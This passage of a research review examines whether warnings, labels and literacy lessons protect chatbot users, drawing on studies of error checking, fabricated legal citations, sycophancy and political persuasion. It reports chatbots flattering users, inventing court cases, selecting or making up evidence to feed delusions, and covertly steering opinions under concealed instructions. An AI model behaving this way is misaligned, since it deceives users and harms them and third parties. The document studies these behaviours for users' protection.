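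In this example, an office worker wants a figure for a report. A mistake would cost $20 in embarrassment and extra work. A check would catch 80 percent of errors and take two minutes, or 50 cents' worth of time. The next table is based on the assumption that people check whenever the expected savings exceed the cost of checking.

| Error rate | Expected gain from checking | Do people check? | Errors that get through, per million answers |
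|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.60 | Yes | 20,000 |
| 3% | $0.48 | No | 30,000 |
| 1% | $0.16 | No | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | $0.02 | No | 1,000 |

When the error rate falls from 10 to 3 percent, checking stops being worthwhile, and more errors get through than before. The users are still better off, because each answer costs them an average of 60 cents instead of 90 cents (50 for checking and 40 for missed errors). But if somebody else suffers from the errors, such as a client or a patient, that person is worse off, even though the chatbot has improved and its users are behaving sensibly. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, hardly anyone would look for errors, but a service that gives a billion such answers would still give a million wrong ones.

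Users also have to guess how often a chatbot is wrong, and their own experience is a poor guide. If a chatbot is wrong 1 percent of the time, there is a 61 percent chance that 50 answers in a row will be right. And people rarely discover errors they didn't check for, so someone who has never caught a mistake may still be using a chatbot that makes them regularly.

Chatbots may also improve unevenly. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analyzed 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. It rated roughly one in five as high-risk and found no improvement as OpenAI upgraded its models. When the ratings accounted for what users had previously revealed about themselves, the high-risk share was 13 to 17 percentage points higher. A high-risk rating doesn't mean that the answer was false, so the formula shouldn't use this share as an error rate. But the finding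 is a reason not to assume that a chatbot that has become more reliable on everyday questions has become equally reliable on medical ones.

### Invented court cases

Lawyers who cite nonexistent cases may not have ignored warnings about chatbots, even though they seem to be the clearest example of people who do. In *Mata v. Avianca*, in June 2023, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed citations that ChatGPT had made up. Willison recounts that many people argued that the lawyer should have read the warning on every page of ChatGPT. That warning mentioned inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts", and a lawyer could read and believe it without suspecting that a chatbot might make up an entire court decision.

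That excuse became weaker as the case received publicity and courts punished more lawyers. In 2024, a court in British Columbia ordered a lawyer who had cited invented cases in a child custody dispute to pay costs and audit all her files. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to show why the court should not hold her in contempt over false citations. Blanchard and colleagues, who collected these cases, note that courts treat such filings as a failure of the lawyer's duty to verify rather than an excusable fault in the tool. They cite *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a December 2025 decision by a federal court in Oregon, as an example.

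Lawyers have a strong financial reason to check a chatbot's citations. A search of a legal database will almost always reveal that a case doesn't exist. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, a five-minute search costs $25. If a false citation costs $10,000 in penalties and lost business (an invented but modest figure), checking saves money on average when more than one citation in 400 is false. So lawyers who don't check are probably not weighing costs in the way Herley described. They may underestimate the error rate, or assume that a colleague or the software has already checked. Marketing can encourage that assumption. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalized an order against DoNotPay, with a $193,000 penalty, for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

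The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving material that AI invented. Blanchard and colleagues report that it contained 1,434 cases worldwide on May 14, 2026. They see the continuing flow of cases as a sign that awareness, policies and general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional or burdensome.

The database shows that publicity and sanctions have not stopped everyone. It can't show that they failed, because it counts the filings that went wrong but not the people who used AI to prepare a filing. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 100 contain invented cases. Two years later they file a million, and 1,000 contain invented cases. The count has risen tenfold, but the rate has fallen from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, perhaps because most lawyers followed the warnings. The count can also rise because judges and opposing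 lawyers have learned to look for false citations and catch a larger share of them.

Even a falling rate of false citations wouldn't prove that warnings worked, since newer models may invent fewer cases. Courts adopt rules on AI at different times, which makes a better test possible. Researchers could draw random samples of filings from courts with and without a new rule, before and after it took effect, and look up every citation. If false citations became rarer where the rule applied and not elsewhere, some of the decline could be attributed to the rule. They would have to analyze lawyers separately from people who represent themselves, who have less reason to know about the rules or the sanctions.

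## Labels saying that a chatbot may flatter its users

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate its user even when the user is wrong. A sycophantic chatbot may tell someone who admits to treating a friend badly that they did what was right for them. The tendency comes largely from training. Developers adjust chatbots to earn good ratings from people, and people often give good ratings to answers that agree with them.

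Users can't easily check a chatbot's opinion about who was at fault in a quarrel, because they can't look up the answer the way a lawyer can look up a court case. Some researchers and legislators have therefore considered labels that warn users about the chatbot itself.

### How flattery affects people in a dispute

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models side with their users. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that all the posters were in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behavior an average of 51 percent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

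The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Half, chosen at random, got a chatbot that endorsed their behavior, and the other half got one that disapproved.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their ways. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants who wrote a message to the other person apologized or admitted fault 75 percent of the time after a critical reply and 50 percent after a flattering one.

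One of the experiments gave an early hint about labels. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore compared encouragement with criticism, and the criticism may account for some of the difference in results.

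Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who used no chatbot, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 participants decision problems from economics, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and first asked which way they were leaning. Some participants then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to none.

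The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without it. On problems with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. When the chatbot was more sycophantic, people's choices converged less, but they were no further apart than without a chatbot. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 percent expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

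The two papers may differ because the chatbot could contribute more on investing than on quarrels. It may have a good deal of information about investing that the user lacks, and some of that reaches the user despite the flattery. In a quarrel, it has only what the user has told it. Also, many of the economic problems had no correct answer, so convergence on them isn't necessarily an improvement.

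### Three banners above a chat

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels protect people in disputes. They recruited 2,800 people online and analyzed the answers of 2,610. Each participant had been in a dispute similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and to suggest actions only if the user asked.

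One group saw no label, and each of the others saw a banner above the chat the whole time. The basic banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The sycophancy banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The impact banner repeated that warning and added that such behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, which suggests that laws requiring only such a disclosure may do little. The two stronger banners made people see the chatbot as less trustworthy, less objective and less worth returning to. But they did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or whether they intended to repair the relationship.

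The next table compares these effects with the effect of flattery itself, all in Cohen's d. The values in the flattery column are rough conversions of results from Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment.

| Rating after the chat | Flattering vs. critical chatbot | Sycophancy banner vs. none | Impact banner vs. none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
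| Trust in its ability | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | +0.63 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair | −0.26 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

On these figures, the stronger banners offset between a third and two-thirds of the extra trust that flattery creates, but only about an eighth of the increase in users' feeling that they are in the right.

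This comparison is better evidence of a gap than the banners' effects alone. The impact banner lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by a similar 0.09, although only the first effect was statistically significant.

### Whether the banners failed

Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues decided they would conclude that a banner had failed only if the confidence interval excluded improvements of 0.15 or more.

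| Banner | Largest plausible drop in feeling right | Largest plausible rise in intention to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Sycophancy | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Impact | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Only two of the six results clearly meet the rule, both for intention to repair. One falls right at the limit and three exceed it. The experiment found no benefit, but a small one remains possible. A drop of 0.20 in feeling right would undo almost a third of the effect of flattery, and a rise of 0.17 in intention to repair would undo about two-thirds, but the best estimates are much smaller. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic chatbot caused in political discussions.

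Everyone in the banner experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much harm a label could have undone. The 0.63 in the earlier table overstates that harm because it comes from a comparison with a critical chatbot. If a label worked perfectly, people would ignore the flattery and return to the opinion they had before the chat, but they wouldn't become as self-critical as people whom a chatbot had just criticized.

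Some participants were presumably right about their dispute, and becoming less sure would not help them. A label that made everyone doubt themselves would have the same flaw as the warning that makes users reject good and bad answers alike. To test whether a label does this, researchers would need disputes in which outsiders agree on who was at fault, with some participants in the right and others in the wrong.

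The experiment also measured only participants' intentions, not whether they called the friend they had argued with. Behavior usually changes less than intentions do, so a small increase in the intention to apologize might lead to very few extra apologies.

### How true facts can mislead a rational user

Some people have come to believe extraordinary things after long conversations with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family and, on the chatbot's advice, took more ketamine. Torres eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but this suspicion did not end his delusion.

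Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, investigated whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. No people took part. The researchers simulated a user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts at 50 percent for each. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

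1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 percent chance that she will say so.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Because vaccines are safe, each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
3. The chatbot mentions one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what the user has just said, and makes it up if necessary.
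4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always. They cite an estimated rate of 50 to 70 percent for real models.

Suppose the first reply points to danger. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so she thinks this reply had a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe. Her belief that they are dangerous becomes

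(0.50 × 3/5) ÷ (0.50 × 3/5 + 0.50 × 2/5) = 0.60.

Every further reply that points to danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and every reply that points to safety divides them by 1.5. Once she has seen twelve more replies pointing to danger than to safety, she is over 99 percent sure. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral, because someone that certain might cancel a vaccination.

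If the chatbot always flatters her, she has a 50 percent chance of ending up there within 100 rounds. Its replies then contain no real information, and her first stated opinion determines which way her beliefs move. Even a chatbot that flatters a tenth of the time misleads significantly more users than an impartial one.

Even a chatbot that is prevented from making things up can choose which true fact to mention. When a user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot supports her 40 percent of the time. A sycophantic one can support her whenever at least one of its two facts points to danger. The chance that both point to safety is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it can offer her a true supporting fact 64 percent of the time.

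The user's opinions and the chatbot's replies can reinforce each other. When she says that vaccines are safe, the chatbot points to danger only if both facts do, which happens 16 percent of the time. While she is undecided, she is equally likely to voice either opinion, and 40 percent of replies point to danger, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71 percent sure of the danger, she voices that opinion so often that over half of the replies support it. She reaches that point after three more alarming replies than reassuring ones, and from then on true facts tend to lead her further from the truth. By a calculation from these settings, a chatbot that always selects facts this way would make roughly 15 percent of users nearly certain of the falsehood, compared with fewer than 1 percent for an impartial one.

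### What a warning does in the model

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but did not tell her how often. She worked this out during the conversation from how regularly the replies supported what she had just said, and discounted them accordingly.

The warning makes catastrophic spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy but doesn't eliminate them. If the chatbot can make things up and flatters the warned user in 10 to 50 percent of its replies, she is still at greater risk than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, the flattery is so frequent that she soon recognizes it. A chatbot limited to true facts misleads more warned users than one that can make things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

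The remaining risk is small for a user who understands how the chatbot works. If she starts out 50 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she can become 99 percent sure only if the replies she gets are at least 99 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. If vaccines are safe, she can get replies that misleading in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues respond that small risks matter at this scale, since 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

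The model therefore gives some support to warnings. It also shows that a user can be misled without being lazy or foolish, which is a reason not to blame people like Torres. But it can't predict how much a label would help real people, because the simulated user remembers every reply, applies the warning perfectly and gets no pleasure from being told she is right.

Chandra and colleagues treat her as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That limit applies only to someone who, like her, has no other source of information for 100 rounds. A real person can ask a doctor or a friend.

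Some people may learn to discount flattery without a label. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, chatbot advice brought the choices of people who used AI at least weekly closer together than those of less frequent users. They suggest that regular users know roughly how sycophantic chatbots are and allow for it. But frequent users may also differ in other ways, such as how well they phrase their questions.

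### Why people might distrust a chatbot and still agree with it

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people through feelings that a label doesn't affect. Their banners didn't change how understood, validated or cared for people felt. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes five studies with 3,075 people, in which most participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot because it made them feel understood, not because of its advice.

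That explains why people like sycophantic chatbots, but it explains less well why people believe them. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, persuasion depended on whether the reply took the user's side, and a warm, humanlike style was no more persuasive than a neutral, machinelike one. PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* reports that in separate experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people enjoyed the chatbot because it validated them, but their opinions became more extreme and more certain because of one-sided facts.

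The omission of the other person's side of the story may therefore matter more than the praise. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A banner can make users suspicious of a reply, but it doesn't show a user who excluded a friend how that friend felt. Readers in Spearing and colleagues' study may have been in a similar position with the AI-written article on trickle-down economics.

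Another possible explanation is the third-person effect, people's tendency to believe that a bias affects others more than themselves. A user may accept that chatbots flatter people but assume that they would notice if it happened to them. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw the stronger banners rated the replies in their own conversation as less objective. They had applied the warning to themselves at least a little. Researchers could test the idea by asking participants how much the chatbot had flattered them and how much it would flatter other people.

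People may also believe that they deserved the praise. The banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they are wrong, but it would also agree with them when they are right. Someone already sure of being right could believe the warning and see no reason to reconsider. This may be especially hard to overcome, because users have to doubt their own conduct as well as the chatbot. They don't have to doubt their own conduct to heed a warning that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them, and that kind of warning has worked in at least one trial.

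Recognizing flattery may not stop it from influencing users. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research on salespeople and other human flatterers in which compliments still influenced people who recognized them as insincere.

No experiment with labels has directly tested any of these explanations. Each suggests a different remedy. If people don't think the warning applies to them, a label could point to a particular one-sided reply. If they lack the other person's point of view, the chatbot would have to supply it.

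### Changing the chatbot instead

A company can also make the chatbot less sycophantic, so that users have less to guard against. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, according to a BBC report that Cheng and colleagues cite. Small changes can sometimes help. A Stanford news article (2026) about Cheng and colleagues' research reports that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

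Changing the chatbot can have a much larger effect than labeling it, at least on how strongly people feel they are in the right. A better chatbot would side with users when they are right and challenge them when they are wrong, rather than approve or disapprove of everyone.

The potential benefit is easier to see on questions with a correct answer. Dewey Labs' newsletter article *why does ai always agree with you* reports an experiment by Batista and Griffiths in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. In this puzzle, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people tend to test only examples that fit their first guess. With an unbiased AI, 29.5 percent found the rule, compared with 5.9 percent with a sycophantic one. People using ordinary ChatGPT did no better than those using the deliberately sycophantic AI.

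A less agreeable chatbot may also be less popular. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with versions instructed to be objective or sycophantic. In a standard test, the ordinary chatbot agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time, the objective one 54.8 percent and the most sycophantic one 89.5 percent. The objective chatbot was also more accurate when users pressed it to change its answer, but people found it less respectful and less satisfying.

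Cheng and colleagues worry that such preferences give companies a reason to keep their chatbots sycophantic. In their experiments, people rated flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to want to use the chatbot again. Conlon and Schwardmann are less pessimistic. Their participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and a comparison of 102 other models showed no rise in sycophancy over time. Both findings can be true if people prefer agreement to criticism but already get as much agreement as they want. In that case, market pressure may keep sycophancy near its current level.

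*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that when developers make a chatbot resist its users, it can also resist good corrections. If a user points out a real error in a calculation, the chatbot should change its answer. A test that only counts how often a chatbot gives in would reward one that never admits a mistake.

For personal disputes, Ibrahim and colleagues propose a gentler approach. Before offering any judgment, the chatbot could present several points of view or ask questions that help users think through what happened. It might ask how the friend would describe the same evening. Users would then get some of what a sycophantic reply leaves out, without being told that they behaved badly. However, people in Cheng and colleagues' research often took neutral replies as approval, so developers would have to test whether such questions lead users to reconsider.

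## Warnings that a chatbot may try to persuade

The banners about flattery changed people's opinions of the chatbot more than their opinions of their own conduct. Warnings about persuasion have worked better, and their results are the strongest evidence so far that a few sentences can protect chatbot users.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants rated a political view, exchanged at least three rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to change it, and then rated it again. Before the chat, some of them read that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. This warning was almost as general as the notice on ChatGPT, since readers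 couldn't tell from it whether this particular chatbot would do any of these things.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy. On a 100-point scale that averaged five answers, the warning reduced the shift toward the chatbot's side by 1.81 points (confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 subjects, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The same warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points (−0.04 to 6.51), just short of statistical significance. Another group was also told which side the chatbot would argue for, and they shifted 3.50 points less than people who got no warning (0.06 to 6.93). The experiment detected no added effect from naming the side, though it could have missed a difference of two or three points.

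Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the shift by 48.1 percent (36.8 to 59.5). General trust in AI did not clearly fall. The estimated drop was 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from a drop of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69.

### Half or a quarter

The pooled reduction was 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40). People who saw no warning shifted by an average of 8.42 points, so the reduction was 24 percent, half the published percentage.

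The two summaries differ because they weight the experiments differently. The 2.06 is close to the first experiment's result, which counted for more because it was more precise. The 8.42 seems to weight both experiments about equally. Its very wide interval, from 0.50 to 16.34, suggests that people shifted much further in one experiment than in the other. The next table roughly reconstructs the calculation, using guesses for the shifts that fit the published averages.

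| | First experiment | Second experiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift without a warning (guessed) | 4 points | 13 points | 8.5 points, counting both equally |
| Reduction with a warning | 1.8 points | 3.4 points | 2.1 points, with five-sixths of the weight on the first |
| Reduction as a share of the shift | 45% | 26% | 42%, weighted the same way |

The 24 percent comes from dividing a reduction that mostly reflects the first experiment by a shift that reflects both, so it isn't a good estimate for either experiment. If the reconstruction is roughly right, the warning removed nearly half of a small shift on housing and about a quarter of a larger shift on the other subjects. The percentages for individual subjects are too imprecise to confirm this difference.

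The shift is also an unreliable measure of persuasion. Orchinik and Rand had the chatbot argue for a higher answer with people who first answered below 40 and for a lower one with people who first answered above 60. But people's answers vary slightly from moment to moment. Someone who would usually answer 42 might happen to answer 35, talk to a chatbot that argues for a higher answer, and then answer 42 again. That counts as seven points of persuasion even if the chatbot had no influence. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low answers to be followed by more typical ones.

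Regression to the mean affects people with and without a warning alike, so the reduction in points is still sound. But it inflates the total shift used to calculate the percentage reduction. If regression to the mean accounted for two of the 8.42 points, persuasion would account for 6.42, and the 2.06-point reduction would be 32 percent of that instead of 24 percent of the total. The percentages therefore probably understate how much the warning protected people.

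### What participants may have guessed

People who have just read that AI can manipulate them may guess that the researchers hope to see resistance, and report an unchanged opinion to please them. If so, they would presumably also have reported less trust in AI and resisted more after the more explicit warning. The results showed neither effect clearly, which counts slightly against this explanation, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

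Participants in the first experiment also chose whether $100 should go to Right to the City, which works to prevent gentrification, or Smart Growth America, which promotes mixed-use housing and zoning reform. This choice is closer to behavior than a rating is, but Orchinik and Rand report it only as one of the five answers in the average, so readers can't tell whether the warning changed what people did with the money. Each choice counted as 0 or 100, so the whole 1.81-point effect could have come from the donation if the warning stopped about 9 people in 100 from switching. It could also have come entirely from the other four answers, at 2.3 points each.

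### An independent test

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) avoided the problem with the denominator. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen at random regardless of what the participant thought. The first group saw no label. The second saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the content was AI-generated. For the third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its aim, and the banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

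Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot, as 98 percent of those who saw no label did. The instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (4.4 to 9.2), or about half.

This supports the more optimistic reading of the American experiments, although the warning here was much fuller and told people what this particular chatbot would do, not just what chatbots can do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which earlier research had found people fairly easy to persuade.

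In the chats, 15.5 percent of participants who had read the instructions openly disagreed with the chatbot, for example by writing that they were not convinced, compared with 7.1 percent of those who saw no label. This difference makes it harder to argue that participants were only trying to please.

Neither trial shows whether the warnings improved people's judgment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from a study by Hackenburg and colleagues. In that study, 62 percent of an older model's factual claims were accurate under those instructions, compared with 78 percent under others. If the newer chatbot was similarly accurate, people who resisted it rejected many false claims and an even larger number of true ones.

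### How often chatbots get the chance to persuade

Everyone in these trials had a conversation designed to persuade them, and such conversations may be rare in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Views in that group moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations.

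The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40 percent of the group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. A warning that halved the chatbot's effect would prevent a shift of only 0.017 standard deviations. It would also appear repeatedly in harmless conversations, so users would probably habituate to it. A warning seems more useful where persuasion is the purpose of the conversation, as with a campaign's chatbot.

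A company that secretly steers its users is unlikely to warn them, but a school or a public agency could give people the general warning text that Orchinik and Rand used.

### Why people resist after a warning

Both warning trials draw on the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994. In this theory, people learn from experience how others try to influence them, and they interpret a message differently once they recognize a tactic. For example, shoppers give less weight to a compliment on a coat from a salesperson on commission than from a stranger. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews work on this idea, adds that disclosures about AI content often change how people evaluate it more readily than what they select or share.

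Forewarning means telling people about an attempt at persuasion before it begins. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled 17 experiments in which some people received a warning before a message that opposed their views. They were less persuaded than people who received the same message without a warning (Cohen's d = −0.42, interval −0.63 to −0.22).

In 20 experiments that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, people had already moved toward the position the message would argue for (d = 0.43). Wood and Quinn suggest that people shift their opinions early because they dislike feeling gullible. The effect was large when people expected to hear from an expert (d = 0.71) and absent when they expected to hear from a peer (d = −0.04).

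The later resistance seems to depend on having time to think. In three of the experiments, researchers distracted some people between the warning and the message, and those people showed no resistance. People usually resisted more when the subject directly affected them. Both findings fit the idea that a warning leads people to prepare counterarguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also reported more counterarguing after they read the chatbot's instructions, but not significantly more anger.

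The older experiments averaged only 95 participants, so selective publication may have inflated their average effect, as it did for nudges. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's larger trial found a smaller effect (0.25).

### Playing the part of a model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer preparation. Participants spent about 15 minutes pretending to be an AI model in training. They predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated sample answers and picked the better of two responses, while a score showed how well they were doing. Some exercises involved persuasion, such as writing messages that encourage people to lose weight. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

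The 274 participants then each talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means, and the third promoted certain hotels. The odds that a participant paid or picked a promoted hotel were 42 percent lower in the role-play group than in the control group (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.35 to 0.96). If half of the control group did so, about 37 percent of the role-play group would have. Participants knew the money was imaginary, and the interval includes effects close to zero.

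The role-play raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy from 51 to 55 out of 70. But people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade, so self-rated literacy doesn't seem to explain the effect. The exercise may have worked mainly as a long forewarning. Comparing it with the history video can't settle this, because the two differed in both content and format.

Participants gave in less often to both the charity and the swindler, which suggests general resistance to persuasion. Among those who did pay, the role-play group gave the charity more than the control group did ($72 against $63) and gave the swindler less ($43 against $61). That could be a sign of better judgment, but the comparison includes only the few people who chose to pay.

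### Why labels about flattery did worse

The contrast with the flattery labels is partly due to measurement. If opinions in Orchinik and Rand's experiments varied about as much as in the British experiment, their 2.06-point effect amounts to a d of about 0.08. The two stronger flattery banners reduced people's feeling of being in the right by about as much, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect because they asked for opinions both before and after the chat, which removes much of the variation between people. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the feeling of being in the right only after the chat.

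The British effect of 0.25 is still clearly larger, and a trial of warnings about advertising helps narrow down the reasons. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), e-book readers chose a book while a chatbot promoted a fifth of the titles on offer. Of those who got no warning, 61.2 percent chose a promoted book, compared with 55.5 percent of those who were told beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books and who saw "Sponsored" labels on them. The difference was not significant, and the two groups took part in separate experiments weeks apart. When the chatbot only listed the promoted books first, without arguing for them, 26.8 percent chose one, so the warning removed at most a small part of the chatbot's influence.

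| Subject | Side the chatbot took | How the warning appeared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | Usually against the user's view | Text before the chat | Opinion before and after, plus a donation | Shift cut by 48% |
| UK policies | Chosen at random | Card before, banner during | Opinion before and after | Shift cut by about half |
| Books | The seller's | Warning before, labels during | Choice of a book | No significant change |
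| Personal disputes | The user's | Banner during | Feeling in the right, afterwards | No significant change |

Timing can't be the whole explanation. In the British trial, the AI label had no effect, even though it came on the same kind of card and banner as the instructions and people had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds. The book buyers also had their warning in advance. A flattery warning might still work better if people read it before the chat, when they have time to think, but none of these trials tested that.

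Knowing about someone else's motive doesn't always stop people from being persuaded either. The book buyers knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books, and most of them still chose one of those books. They may not have minded, since a sponsored book can still be good, and they had no settled opinion to defend.

The effect of a warning more likely depends on whether the chatbot opposes the user. People can answer a chatbot that disagrees with them using arguments they already believe, but to resist one that flatters them, they have to argue against their own views. Wood and Quinn found four studies in which people expected a message that took a stronger version of their own position. The warning had no significant effect on their opinions (d = −0.10), although these studies measured opinions before the message arrived.

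Ibrahim and colleagues suggest instead that flattery is hard to discount because it concerns the user's view of themselves rather than a claim about the world. But labels also failed in Marvel and Ju's study on politics, so this is probably not the full explanation.

The British trial offers some evidence against the idea that opposition is what matters. Its chatbot also tried to strengthen the views of people who already supported the policy, and the instructions seem to have increased counterarguing about as much among these supporters as among opponents. The same data could show whether the instructions also protected supporters from persuasion, if the analysis accounts for their having less room to move up the scale.

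A new experiment could better separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to discuss either a policy or a quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either agreed or disagreed with them. Half of each group would read a warning beforehand, and everyone would rate their views before and after the chat. If, on both subjects, the warning worked against chatbots that disagreed but not against those that agreed, its effect would depend more on whether the chatbot agreed than on the subject.

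## Lessons in how chatbots work and fail

A short warning can tell people that chatbots make mistakes, but it leaves little room to explain why and gives no practice in dealing with those mistakes. Lessons in AI literacy can provide both the explanation and the practice. AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and having the skill to use them well. A few researchers have tested whether teaching people about chatbots changes how they use them.

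### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. All of them read a brief introduction to what ChatGPT is good for. Nineteen, chosen at random, also read that it works by predicting the next word, that it can fail at simple math and logic, and that it sounds confident even when it is wrong. They also saw screenshots of some of its mistakes. They took about four minutes to read the whole text.

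The students then worked on eight math puzzles meant for seventh and eighth graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a real ChatGPT answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Students either accepted the answer or solved the puzzle themselves.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 80.9 − 55.9 = 25.0 points |
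| Introduction and lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 63.2 − 48.7 = 14.5 points |

The taught students accepted 7 percentage points fewer wrong answers, but also 18 points fewer right ones. Their extra caution was no better at screening out wrong answers than rejecting answers at random. If they had randomly rejected enough answers to lower their acceptance of right ones from 80.9 to 63.2 percent, they would have accepted about 44 percent of the wrong ones, which is fewer than they did.

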